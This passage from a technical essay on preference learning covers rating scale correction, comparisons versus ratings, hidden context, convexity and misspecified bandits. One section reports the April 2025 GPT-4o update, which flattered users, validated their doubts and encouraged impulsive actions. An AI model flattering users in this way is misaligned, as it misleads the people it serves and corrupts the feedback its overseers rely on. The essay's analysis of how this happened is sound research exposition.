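where φ(x) no longer includes a constant. Least squares then estimates θ only from differences within each user's ratings. It has the same effect as subtracting the user's average rating from every rating and the user's average features from every list of features. Subtracting only the average rating is a mistake. If one user saw only answers of length 0.4 and another only the longest answers, both would end up with an average of zero, and a real difference of 1.8 stars would disappear.

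Offsets are hard to estimate from a few ratings. Suppose users' offsets typically differ from the average by 0.5 stars and noise is 0.9 stars. Even if the system already knows the utilities, an offset estimated from three ratings is typically off by 0.52 stars, so subtracting it in full is slightly worse than the 0.5-star error from making no correction. Multiplying the estimated offset by 0.48 before subtracting it reduces the typical error to 0.36 stars. This may partly explain why John Langford, programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, found normalising reviewers' scores "significantly harmful", as quoted in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018).

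Users also differ in how much of the scale they use, so each user needs a second parameter, a stretch. Suppose one user prefers length 0.2 to length 0.6 by one star, and another has an equally strong opposite preference but spreads ratings twice as widely. The average of their ratings then favours length 0.6 by half a star. Dividing each user's ratings by their standard deviation removes the imbalance, but it assumes that everyone saw an equally varied set of outputs. In PRISM, the opening turn showed responses from up to four different models, and later turns showed two responses from the same model. Scores varied less in the later turns because the responses were more alike. Dividing by the standard deviation would treat a participant who mostly rated later turns as someone who uses a narrow range.

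*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* uses a slider because it records how strong a preference is and because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. The paper acknowledges that the slider adds noise and makes people harder to compare. To rank the 21 models, it converts the scores into wins and losses between pairs of models and treats gaps of up to five points as ties. It leaves offsets for individual participants to future work, so its results don't show how much of the unexplained variation comes from differences in scale use.

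Training a separate model for each person avoids the problem altogether if there are enough ratings. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers rate the same 2,000 research ideas from −2 to 2 and trained a reward model on each one's ratings. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as a researcher's ratings.

| Ratings to predict | Model trained on researcher 1 | Model trained on researcher 2 |
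|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% |

A constant shift or stretch can't affect these percentages, because it doesn't change the order of a person's ratings. The gaps of 1.9 and 5.3 points are therefore more likely to reflect differences in taste, and they are small compared with what the two researchers have in common. Results from two people are weak evidence about users in general, but they suggest that pooling ratings can be worthwhile once the system has corrected for scale use.

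### Anchors and item response models

A designer can measure differences in scale use directly by having every user rate the same few outputs, known as anchors. Suppose two anchors are worth 2.4 and 4.2 stars on the common scale, and a user gives them averages of 3.0 and 3.9. The user's stretch is then 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 and the offset is 3.0 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.8. But with one rating of each anchor and noise of 0.9 stars, the stretch would have a typical error of 0.7, so the calculation needs many repeated ratings or a prior. It also assumes that users agree on what the anchors are worth, so someone who dislikes an anchor's subject will look like a strict rater. Good anchors are outputs on which tastes hardly differ, such as a correct answer to a factual question and the same answer with an obvious error.

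Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses questions as anchors. It places people who took different tests on one scale by means of the questions that the tests have in common. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, applied it to search results. A language model first compared the documents found for each query, which gave every document a score v. These scores ranked documents within a query but had no common scale across queries. The model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether it was on topic to whether it treated the topic in depth. The probability of a yes to question c for a document found by query j is

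1 / (1 + exp(−γ_c[τⱼv + αⱼ − β_c]))

Each query j has its own offset αⱼ and stretch τⱼ. The difficulty β_c and sharpness γ_c depend only on the question c, and using the same values for every query puts the adjusted scores on a common scale. A document whose adjusted score τⱼv + αⱼ equals β_c has a 50% chance of a yes. Because τⱼ is positive, the adjustment never changes the order of documents within a query.

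The stretch mattered because it varied about threefold between queries. Schmidt and colleagues compared each query's average score with the average grade that human annotators gave its documents. The correlation was 0.54 for the raw scores and 0.80 for the adjusted ones.

A designer could use the same formula for people, replacing the query with the user and asking questions such as "Could you use this answer without changing it?" But in the search study a single language model answered every question, so each question meant the same thing throughout. Users may apply different standards to both the questions and the star ratings. A strict user who also answers "no" more often would look like someone who had received bad answers.

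### Scores with an unknown scale

Wang and Shah showed that scores can contain information beyond each person's ranking of the items, even if each person may distort their scores in any way that keeps better items above worse ones. Their proof, which contradicts a common view, covers the hardest case, in which two people each score a different item. Neither person ranks anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better.

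Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Always picking the item with the higher score is right if the lenient reviewer happens to get the better item and wrong otherwise, so it succeeds half the time. However, the gap between the scores is 0.8 when the choice is right and only 0.4 when it is wrong. Wang and Shah use this by picking the higher-scored item with probability

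½[1 + g/(1 + g)]

where g is the gap. This succeeds 72% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, an average of 54%. They prove that the method beats guessing whatever the distortions are, because a wrong choice always comes with a smaller gap than the right choice would have had if the reviewers had swapped items. They also prove that no rule without a random element can guarantee this.

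The proof requires items to be assigned to people at random, which an adaptive assistant doesn't do, and the gain in this example is small. The result still shows that converting ratings into rankings discards information, even when the designer knows nothing about how people use the scale.

### When ratings bend the scale

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied how a bend in the scale slows learning. Earlier models wrote a rating as utility plus an unknown bias for each output plus noise. With such a bias, the best output can get lower ratings than others forever, so no method is certain to find it. Ji and colleagues instead write

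y = h(u, ε)

where ε is a random disturbance, normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and h can be any function that meets three conditions. Let h̄(u) be the average rating for utility u.

- h̄ rises strictly with utility, from h̄(0) = 0, and stays within the same range as utility.
- For each utility, the rating is a polynomial in ε, with errors that are symmetric around the average rating.
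- Differences in average ratings and differences in utility must stay roughly in line. For any two values p > q in the range, h̄⁻¹(p) − h̄⁻¹(q) is at most a constant times h̄⁻¹(p − q), and h̄(p) − h̄(q) is at most a constant times h̄(p − q).

The first condition requires two outputs of equal utility to have the same average rating, so it rules out users who rate one higher because it flatters them. The model therefore covers only distortions that leave the best output with the highest average rating.

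Their learner receives a fixed set of ratings and can't collect more. It uses a lower-confidence rule, the reverse of the upper-confidence rule for choosing the next output. The rule subtracts a penalty from each output's average rating, with a smaller penalty for outputs that have more ratings, then picks the output with the highest result. The penalty protects against outputs that look good because of one or two lucky ratings. When noise is additive and normal, the rule works under partial coverage, meaning the data need to include ratings of the best output but not of every other output.

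Ji and colleagues prove that the rule can fail if the designer knows only the variance of the noise and not its shape. In their example, the expected loss is a fixed fraction of the range of utilities, however many ratings the dataset contains. The example relies on poor outputs with very few ratings each and on noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

For example, suppose the noise is proportional to ε|ε|, and the penalty for an output with one rating is three standard deviations. A single rating exceeds its average by more than the penalty 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.13% for normal noise. Among 100 poor outputs with one rating each, the chance that at least one rating exceeds its average by that much is 68%, compared with 13% for normal noise. If the designer knows the shape of the noise, a larger penalty restores convergence.

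This result matters less for stars than for unbounded scores. An error on a five-star scale can't exceed the scale's width, so a penalty based on that width is always safe, though large. Also, if an output got its one high rating by luck, an assistant that can show it again would soon find out.

Their other result holds even when the data cover every output equally. It concerns the case

h̄(u) = u²

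with utility between 0 and 1. Let one output have utility 0 and another a small utility δ, so that their average ratings are 0 and δ². With n ratings and noise of constant size, the error in the averages is of order σ/√n. The system can't reliably tell the outputs apart until δ² exceeds this, so it can lose a utility of order √σ/n^(1/4). Without the bend, the loss would be of order σ/√n. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times the data instead of 4.

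If ratings have noise of 0.225 (0.9 stars) and each output gets 25 ratings, the difference between two outputs' average ratings has a typical error of 0.064. That error corresponds to a utility gap of 0.064 without the bend and 0.25, or one star on a five-star scale, with it. Halving the gap with the bend to 0.126 would take 400 ratings of each output.

The slow rate applies only near the bottom of the scale, where u² is almost flat. Near the top, squaring makes differences larger, so utilities of 0.9 and 1 get average ratings of 0.81 and 1. The slow rate would therefore hardly affect an assistant that chooses among good answers. A bigger problem for that assistant would be a user who gives nearly all good answers five stars, because this flattens the curve at the top. The curve h̄(u) = 1 − (1 − u)² is flat there, but the third condition excludes it.

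In the example that Ji and colleagues analyse, the noise also shrinks with u², so it is close to zero for outputs of almost no value. Comparing averages would then lose only on the order of 1/√n. Their rule still loses more because it bases the penalty on the largest variance on the scale. For two outputs near the bottom, this penalty can reduce both estimates to zero, and the rule then chooses between them at random.

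### Comparisons with the same distortion

Comparisons remove some distortions. When one user compares two answers to the same prompt, a habit of rating everything higher or lower by the same amount cancels out, and so does a tendency to rate every answer to that prompt highly. A tendency to rate flattering answers higher cancels out only if both answers are equally flattering.

Ji and colleagues show that if comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true utilities, the loss falls at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. However, their bound on the loss contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of prompt–output combinations. With 20 combinations and utilities between 0 and 1, this part of the bound falls below the worst possible loss only after about 185,000 comparisons, ignoring other constants.

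They then gave comparisons the same bend as ratings, so that the user chooses between two outputs according to h̄(u) instead of u. For two outputs with average ratings between 0 and 1, and additive noise with variance σ², they prove that the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better one satisfy

n_ratings / n_comparisons < σ²/4

Ratings therefore need less data than comparisons whenever σ² is at most 4. A direct calculation for normal noise gives a ratio close to σ² rather than σ²/4, which would lower the limit to 1. Star ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 easily meet either limit, because their variance can't exceed 0.25.

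The condition is so easy to meet because comparisons are very noisy in the model. Even between outputs at opposite ends of the scale, the user picks the better one only 73% of the time. An alternative model assumes that the user forms an impression of each output with the same normal error, and reports either the impression itself or which of two impressions is higher. For outputs of similar utility, one comparison then gives about as much information as 1.3 ratings, but less information per output read, because the user has to read two outputs.

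Mathematically, comparisons have no general advantage over ratings when both have the same distortion. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably work well in practice because people make them with less bias and noise than ratings. They inferred this from the success of systems trained on comparisons and did not measure it.

### What comparisons within a prompt leave out

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that comparisons lack information a designer needs. A comparison is ordinal, meaning it records which response is better but not by how much. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and model B writes slightly better prose on two others, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A is far better overall.

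Their proof generalises this example. Two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One user cares more about the first prompt and another about the second, so they prefer different models. But both users make the same choice within each prompt, so their data are identical. Any algorithm that uses only these data must choose the same model for both users and is wrong for one of them. An assistant that uses one length for all of a user's requests has this problem if longer answers help a lot with code and slightly spoil casual conversation.

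The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from its frequency, so a response chosen 95% of the time counts as much better than one chosen 60% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency measures how obvious a difference is rather than how large it is. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also compare each pair only once, which is too few to measure a frequency for that pair.

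Their proof covers comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If a user compares two whole sets of answers, the choice shows how they weigh a better answer to one prompt against a worse answer to another, but this comparison takes much longer.

They don't recommend stars, because nothing makes five stars worth five times as much as one. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labellers did not actually pay. They reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. A reward model trained on these data minimises

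the sum of [r(b) − r(a) − w]²

where r is the model's score for a response and w is the amount for replacing response a with response b. To make labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts by each labeller's standard deviation. This is the stretch correction again, and it treats everyone as caring equally about improvements on average.

They ran several tests of whether the amounts contain useful information. In one, a model trained on amounts predicted the amounts in held-out judgements with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Part of this gap may come from a difference in units, because the model trained on choices produces scores in log-odds.

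The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts selected an acceptable model 44 times and training on choices did so 16 times. Both models counted as acceptable if the labeller had no preference.

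In a simulation with an existing reward model as the judge, training on exact differences in reward produced responses with a 50% higher average reward than training on choices did. The advantage would be smaller if the differences contained human noise. The last test trained a chatbot on the labellers' real judgements.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
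| Preferred response, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The chatbot trained on amounts did better on the pairs that labellers considered important and worse on style, as the theory predicts, but it did not get more pairs right overall. Its gain on Arena-Hard is large as a ratio but only 2.1 percentage points, because both chatbots rarely beat GPT-4.

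### When preferences differ behind the data

Strength of preference also matters when people disagree, or when one person wants different things at different times. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the rater's goal.

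They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each output by its average probability of winning against the alternatives. Least squares on numerical utilities instead converges to the average utility.

Ratings and comparisons can disagree even for a single user. Suppose that in four sessions out of five, the user is in a hurry and values a short answer half a star more than a long one. In the fifth, the user is studying and values the long answer three stars more. The long answer's average rating would be higher by 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 stars, but the user would choose the short answer in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a college-admissions assistant. Most of its users don't need information about grants for low-income students, so training it on comparisons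 would teach it to leave out what the poorer minority needs most.

The Borda count can be written as an output's percentile among all outputs in a context, averaged over contexts. It is therefore unaffected by how widely users spread their ratings or how strongly they feel. Both affect average ratings, so users have more influence if they care more or use the ends of the scale. Dividing ratings by each user's standard deviation removes both effects, which can't be distinguished from ratings alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to strong feelings is not always desirable, because it can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

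The two methods rank outputs in the same order if the variation caused by hidden context is independent between outputs and has the same distribution for each, with a regular shape such as a normal curve. In general, however, even unlimited comparisons can't determine which output has the highest average utility.

Distributional preference learning is their method for detecting the problem. It estimates a mean μ and a spread s for each output instead of a single score, and models the probability that a beats b as

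Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[s(a)² + s(b)²])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that hidden context affects the output. They also calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the visible features explain.

They tested the method on a dataset of comparisons, without telling the model that raters had picked the more helpful response in half of them and the more harmless response in the other half. The r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 on the mixture. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A variant of the new method that estimates a full distribution, and scores each response by the lower end of that distribution, scored the harmful response higher for 13% of the prompts. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness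 fell only from 68% to 66%.

The method still learns from comparisons, so the impossibility result still applies. It estimates the spread by assuming a form for the distribution. A large spread may come from careless rating as well as from real differences in what raters want.

### Flattery in the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

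The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and down, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

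This is the harmful kind of distortion, a shift that depends on the output. If many users rate answers higher because they are flattering, adding users or correcting each user's ratings by a fixed offset won't remove the bias. Comparisons would not necessarily have helped either. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and usage, and the results seemed positive. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model.

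The account contains no measurements, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment. It doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, or whether the same update without them would have been acceptable.

### The state of the rater

A person's condition when giving feedback can also distort their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that paid raters who work under strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper includes predictions and a plan for testing them, but no data from raters. The evidence it cites for strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from ranking a chatbot's answers.

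If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, as hypothesised, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it rises by three percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%. The increase is the same however many raters take part.

Shared working conditions cause a separate problem by making raters' errors similar. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent judgements is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for raters of language models.

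Training can enlarge a small shift. In the Bradley–Terry model, raising the share of comparisons that the comforting response wins from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to its learned advantage. Ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model then multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.12/λ), which more than triples them when λ = 0.1.

Changes in a single user's mood can distort ratings in the same way as pooling two users. Someone who is tired in the evening may rate every answer half a star lower. If most of the answers they receive then are short, short answers will look worse than they are. Including an offset for each session corrects this if the user rates answers of different lengths within sessions. Ratings from one session also contain less information than the same number from separate days. If ratings within a session have a correlation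 of 0.3, twelve ratings from three sessions of four estimate the user's average rating about as precisely as six independent ratings.

### Removing a shift that depends on the output

Correcting for flattery requires the designer to decide that flattery has no value for the user. The system can then include a measure of flattery f among the features while it estimates the weights,

y = φ(x)ᵀθ + cf + ε

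and leave out the term cf when it chooses an answer. To meet the rank condition, the assistant has to show some long answers that do not flatter. Leaving out the term also removes any real benefit that goes with flattery, such as encouragement that helps a beginner continue.

Another approach removes the cue before anyone judges the output. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* instructed all models to answer in at most 50 words, partly so that length would not influence the scores. Gu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each new research idea in neutral wording before their reward model scored it, so that persuasive phrasing alone would not raise its score. Rewriting doesn't help if the flattery is in the content, as when an answer agrees with a mistaken plan.

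Asking for a rating later can help when an answer is hard to judge as it arrives. A user who rates advice about a program after running it has evidence they lacked when they first read the answer. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But for a single user, later requests are likely to bring fewer replies, and the system has to wait longer to use them.

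## When the true preference does not have the assumed shape

Even ratings that measure exactly what a user wants lead to bad choices if the formula fitted to them can't represent the shape of the user's utility. Designers usually respond by assuming a simple shape, such as convex dissatisfaction. Convexity is used in two ways when learning a preference, and only one of them involves an assumption about the user.

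### Two convexity assumptions

The fitting loss, as a function of the weights θ, is the sum of (y − φᵀθ)² over the ratings. Its matrix of second derivatives is 2A, where A is the sum of φφᵀ over the ratings. For any vector v, vᵀAv is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The loss is therefore convex whatever the features and the user's true preference are, and any weights at which its gradient is zero minimize it.

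The other assumption is that dissatisfaction is convex in the output x. This matters when a system searches for the best output by repeatedly moving x a little way down the estimated slope. If dissatisfaction is convex, the search reaches the best output from any starting point. If not, it may stop at an output that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Least squares doesn't need the assumption. With the features 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴, it can fit a curve with two valleys in one calculation, but a search in small steps ends in the valley where it starts.

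Notarnicola and colleagues rely on both kinds of convexity. They argue that users' dissatisfaction is often convex or close to it, and that convexity makes the optimisation much easier. For users with more complicated tastes, they suggest limiting the analysis to a region where the model is approximately convex.

An assistant that chooses from a finite list needs only the fitting loss to be convex. If it drafts eight answers, it can calculate φ(x)ᵀθ̂ for each and send the one with the highest value, whatever the shape of the curve. If answer length is the only feature, it can compare eleven evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 1. One of these is always within 0.05 of the best length, and choosing it loses at most 0.013 stars in the running example. With ten features, a grid of eleven levels each would have about 26 billion points, so the assistant has to compare actual drafts instead.

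### When noise bends the curve the wrong way

Noise can bend the estimated curve the wrong way, especially when the rated lengths are close together. The table shows how this risk falls as ratings are added in the running example, where the noise is 0.9 stars.

| Ratings, spread equally | Lengths 0, 0.5 and 1 | Lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 48% |
| 6 | 5% | 47% |
| 12 | 1% | 46% |
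| 24 | 0.1% | 45% |

Suppose the user gives 4, 3 and 3 stars to answers of length 0, 0.5 and 1. The quadratic through these ratings is 4 − 3x + 2x², which has a minimum at 0.75. An assistant that starts at length 0.8 and follows the slope upward moves to the longest answers, which the user really values at 2.4 stars.

Projection replaces such an estimate with the closest one that bends the right way or not at all, by refitting the ratings under that restriction. Here the refit gives the line 3.83 − x. Simply deleting the term that bends the wrong way would leave 4 − 3x, which predicts one star for the longest answer, although that answer got three. With the refitted line, the assistant moves to the shortest answers, worth 3.4 stars. This is still not the best length, but each answer is worth one star more than it would be without projection.

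With several features, the system has to check more than the weight on each square. Suppose the estimated curvature matrix of dissatisfaction for length and formality is

P̂ = [2 3; 3 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Dissatisfaction curves upwards in each feature alone, but the eigenvalues are 5 and −1, so it curves downwards when an answer becomes longer and less formal at the same time. Replacing the negative eigenvalue with zero gives the nearest convex matrix, in which every entry is 2.5. This ignores the fact that the ratings determine some weights better than others. A better projection minimises

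(θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂)

over all convex quadratics, which gives the same result as refitting the ratings under the constraint. The average of two convex quadratics is also convex, so this problem has no misleading local minima. If the true dissatisfaction is a convex quadratic, the projection never increases the error as measured by this formula. The system should project a copy of the weights and keep the original for recursive least squares, because the update rule no longer gives the least-squares solution once the system has overwritten its estimate.

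Notarnicola and colleagues do not project their estimate, and the constant in their regret bound covers the early rounds instead. It is a constant because the probability of a wrong bend after t ratings falls exponentially with t if the ratings remain informative. The sum of these probabilities over all later rounds is therefore finite, and it becomes as small as we like if we start counting late enough. Before that point, each round can lose only a limited amount, so the total does not depend on T. (For a single weight, their proof doubles the distance from the true curvature to zero, which makes the wrong bend look rarer than it is. The correct probabilities still have a finite sum.)

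In the example, if the ratings rotate through lengths 0, 0.5 and 1, the chance of a wrong bend at any time after the twelfth rating is at most about 4%. The first twelve answers can lose at most 1.8 stars each, or 21.6 in total. Averaged over a million answers, this loss is negligible, but over 50 it is up to 0.43 stars per answer. If the lengths stay between 0.3 and 0.5, it takes about 7,900 ratings for the chance of a wrong bend to fall to 1%.

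### A user who likes both extremes

Sometimes a user's true dissatisfaction is not convex in length. Suppose a user likes very short and very long answers but not those in between, with a dissatisfaction of 0, 1 and 0 at lengths 0, 0.5 and 1. If a convex fit equals a at both ends and b in the middle, then b can be no larger than a, and the squared error is 2a² + (b − 1)². This error is smallest when a = b = 1/3, so the best convex fit is 1/3 at every length and can't rank any answer above another.

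The unconstrained quadratic 4x − 4x² fits the three values exactly, but following its slope downhill is risky. With a step size of 0.1, an assistant that starts at length 0.4 moves to 0.32, then 0.18, then −0.08, which isn't a possible length. Each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.8, so the search never settles. If the assistant stops at the ends of the range, it reaches a length the user likes, but it may stop at the worse end if the two differ. If it starts at exactly 0.5, where the slope is zero, it stays at the worst length. Comparing the predictions for a list of lengths avoids all three problems.

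Projection would do harm here by flattening a correct curve. The designer therefore has to decide whether a bend that contradicts the assumed shape is noise. With ratings spread over the same three lengths and noise of 0.9 stars, it takes about 15 ratings before the estimated weight of −4 on x² is typically two standard errors below zero.

Gradient steps can still work for this user if the operator's own cost curves upwards strongly enough, because only the total has to be convex. With a cost of 5(x − 0.5)², the total is 1 + (x − 0.5)², and its minimum at medium length is the best compromise. With a cost of (x − 0.5)², the total still bends downwards, and the best lengths are at the ends. Simonetto and colleagues use a Gaussian process that can represent such users, but they acknowledge that finding the best output is then hard even when nothing changes over time.

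Two people who share an account can produce the same pattern if each rates only the answers close to their own taste. Suppose one person's dissatisfaction is 2x and the other's is 2 − 2x. The first person rates the short answers, the second rates the long ones, and both rate the medium ones, so the averages are 0, 1 and 0. If each person instead rated half of the answers of every length, the average would be 1 throughout. Mixing their ratings equally at every length can't create two favourites, because an average of convex curves is always convex.

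The pattern can also arise without selective rating if each person's dissatisfaction levels off. If one person's dissatisfaction at the three lengths is 0, 1 and 1 and the other's is 1, 1 and 0, the averages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Neither person's dissatisfaction is convex here.

No single length is right for both people. In the example with straight lines, any length gives them an average dissatisfaction of 1 if they make the same number of requests, while a separate length for each would bring it to 0. If a recorded feature such as the device shows who is asking, the system can fit a separate curve for each person, which takes six weights instead of three. The same approach works for one person who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones when studying.

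### When the fitting loss is not convex

Fitting the weights can itself go wrong if the predicted rating isn't a weighted sum of features. Suppose the probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), where x is the number of examples in an answer and θ is the weight. A user gives a thumbs down to an answer with one example and a thumbs up to one with ten. If the system scores thumbs as 0 and 1 and minimises the squared error, the best weight is about 0.2, with a loss of 0.32. But a search that starts below about −0.5 moves towards more and more negative weights, and its loss settles near 1. At those weights, the predicted probability for the ten-example answer barely changes with θ, so the search hardly corrects the large error on that answer.

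The usual remedy is to minimise the negative log-probability of the observed ratings. For a thumbs-up, this loss is ln(1 + exp(−θᵀφ)), which is convex in θ and has a steep slope when the prediction is very wrong. In the example, the loss has a single minimum at about 0.28.

Sometimes rewriting the formula is enough to make the loss convex. The ideal-point curve c − a(x − z)² gives a squared loss that is not convex in a and z together. Multiplying out the brackets makes the loss convex in the new weights, and the system can then calculate the favourite length z from them.

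Reward factorisation can't be rewritten so simply because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown scoring functions. *Impact of Representation Learning in Linear Bandits* (2020) assumes θ = Bw, which is the model of Pal and colleagues without the personal exceptions, and proves that sharing B across tasks can speed up learning. Finding B is a separate problem. In the smallest case, the system has to find two numbers, w and f, whose product equals a rating of 4. The pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both fit exactly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the squared error is 16. A convex loss can't be higher halfway between two minima than at the minima, so this loss isn't convex.

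At (0, 0) the slope is also zero, so a search that starts there doesn't move, but any small push lets it escape. In this case, every true minimum fits perfectly. When the table of ratings is complete and the loss is squared error, singular value decomposition finds the best factorisation directly. But preference tables are mostly empty, and PReF uses the decomposition only as a starting point.

Designers have several convex substitutes. One is to alternate between fitting the weights with the scoring functions fixed and fitting the scoring functions with the weights fixed. The first step is convex, and so is the second if the scores are linear in the features. Alternating never raises the loss, but it can stop short of the best joint solution. Another approach is to fit all users' weights together as one matrix, with a penalty on the sum of its singular values. This is convex, and it pushes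 the matrix towards a few shared patterns without fixing their number in advance, though the designer still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

The difficulty mainly affects the operator, who trains the shared functions once and can try several starting points. A new user's weights come from a convex fit, so only better features or more informative ratings will improve them, not more computation.

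### What misspecification costs in regret

A convex fitting loss guarantees the best weights for the chosen formula, but the formula may still be wrong. Write the true utility as

u(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ + Δ(x), with |Δ(x)| ≤ ε

where Δ is the misfit. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) calls this ε-uniform misspecification. For the best straight line in answer length, ε is 0.625 stars. If a user's utility drops by two stars as soon as an answer no longer fits on the phone screen, no continuous curve can bring ε below one star.

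Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, proved that a misfit in a single output can be enough to cause regret that grows in proportion to T. Their argument applies to any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T whenever the formula is right. Suppose the algorithm has about √T outputs to choose from, and all but one are clearly bad. To keep its regret low, it can show the bad outputs only about √T times in total, so it shows at least one of them only a few times. If that output were instead the best, in a way that the features don't reflect, the few ratings it gets would be unlikely to change the algorithm's behaviour. The algorithm could then keep showing the best output only rarely and lose a fixed amount per round. In the same way, an assistant with a hundred answer formats could overlook one that the user would love.

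They also showed that OFUL, the optimistic rule from the section on choosing outputs, can fail with only two outputs. Suppose the formula multiplies one feature by a weight, with no constant, and the feature is 1 for the first output and 2 for the second. The outputs are worth −1 and −0.9 stars relative to the middle of the scale, so the second is better. Once the assistant has shown the first output often, it estimates a weight of −1 and predicts −2 for the second. The uncertainty about both predictions shrinks together, so OFUL stops trying the second output.

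Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out how the loss depends on ε. Their algorithm shows a near-optimal design of outputs, fits the weights, drops every output that looks clearly worse than the best, and repeats this with twice as many ratings. For k outputs whose utilities differ by at most 1, its regret is at most of order

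√(dT ln(kT)) + εT√d ln T

The first term comes from noise, and its average per round falls to zero. The second term grows in proportion to T, ignoring the logarithm, so its average per round doesn't shrink.

The factor √d arises because a prediction is a weighted sum of ratings, and each rating's misfit is multiplied by the same weight as the rating. For the best design, the absolute values of these weights add up to at most √d. A quadratic has three coefficients, so its limit is √3 ≈ 1.73, and the quadratic fitted at lengths 0, 0.5 and 1 stays below it. Its prediction at length 0.25 uses weights of 0.375, 0.75 and −0.125, whose absolute values add up to 1.25. Misfits of ε at the rated lengths can therefore shift this prediction by up to 1.25ε.

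The misfit term exceeds the noise term after about (σ/ε)² ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. With noise σ of 0.9 stars, that is 81 ratings for a misfit ε of 0.1 stars and nine for a misfit of 0.3. For a user with 30 ratings, misfits below about 0.16 stars therefore matter less than noise. Larger misfits can be serious, as with the straight line that led the assistant to send the shortest answers.

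Lattimore and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can do much better in general. One output can be far better than all the others while a linear formula hides it almost completely, so finding an output within a small multiple of ε of the best may require trying nearly all of them. The number of trials needed to get within δ of the best can be at least

½ exp[(d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)]

This is about 13 billion outputs for δ = 2ε and the 768 weights of the image system ED-PBRL. With ten weights it is less than one, so the result does not limit formulas with few weights.

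The problem remains even when predictions are accurate on average. When a system predicts the ratings of randomly drawn outputs, the squared error contains ε² without the factor d. But a system that chooses outputs looks for the one with the highest predicted rating, which is often one whose rating the formula overestimates.

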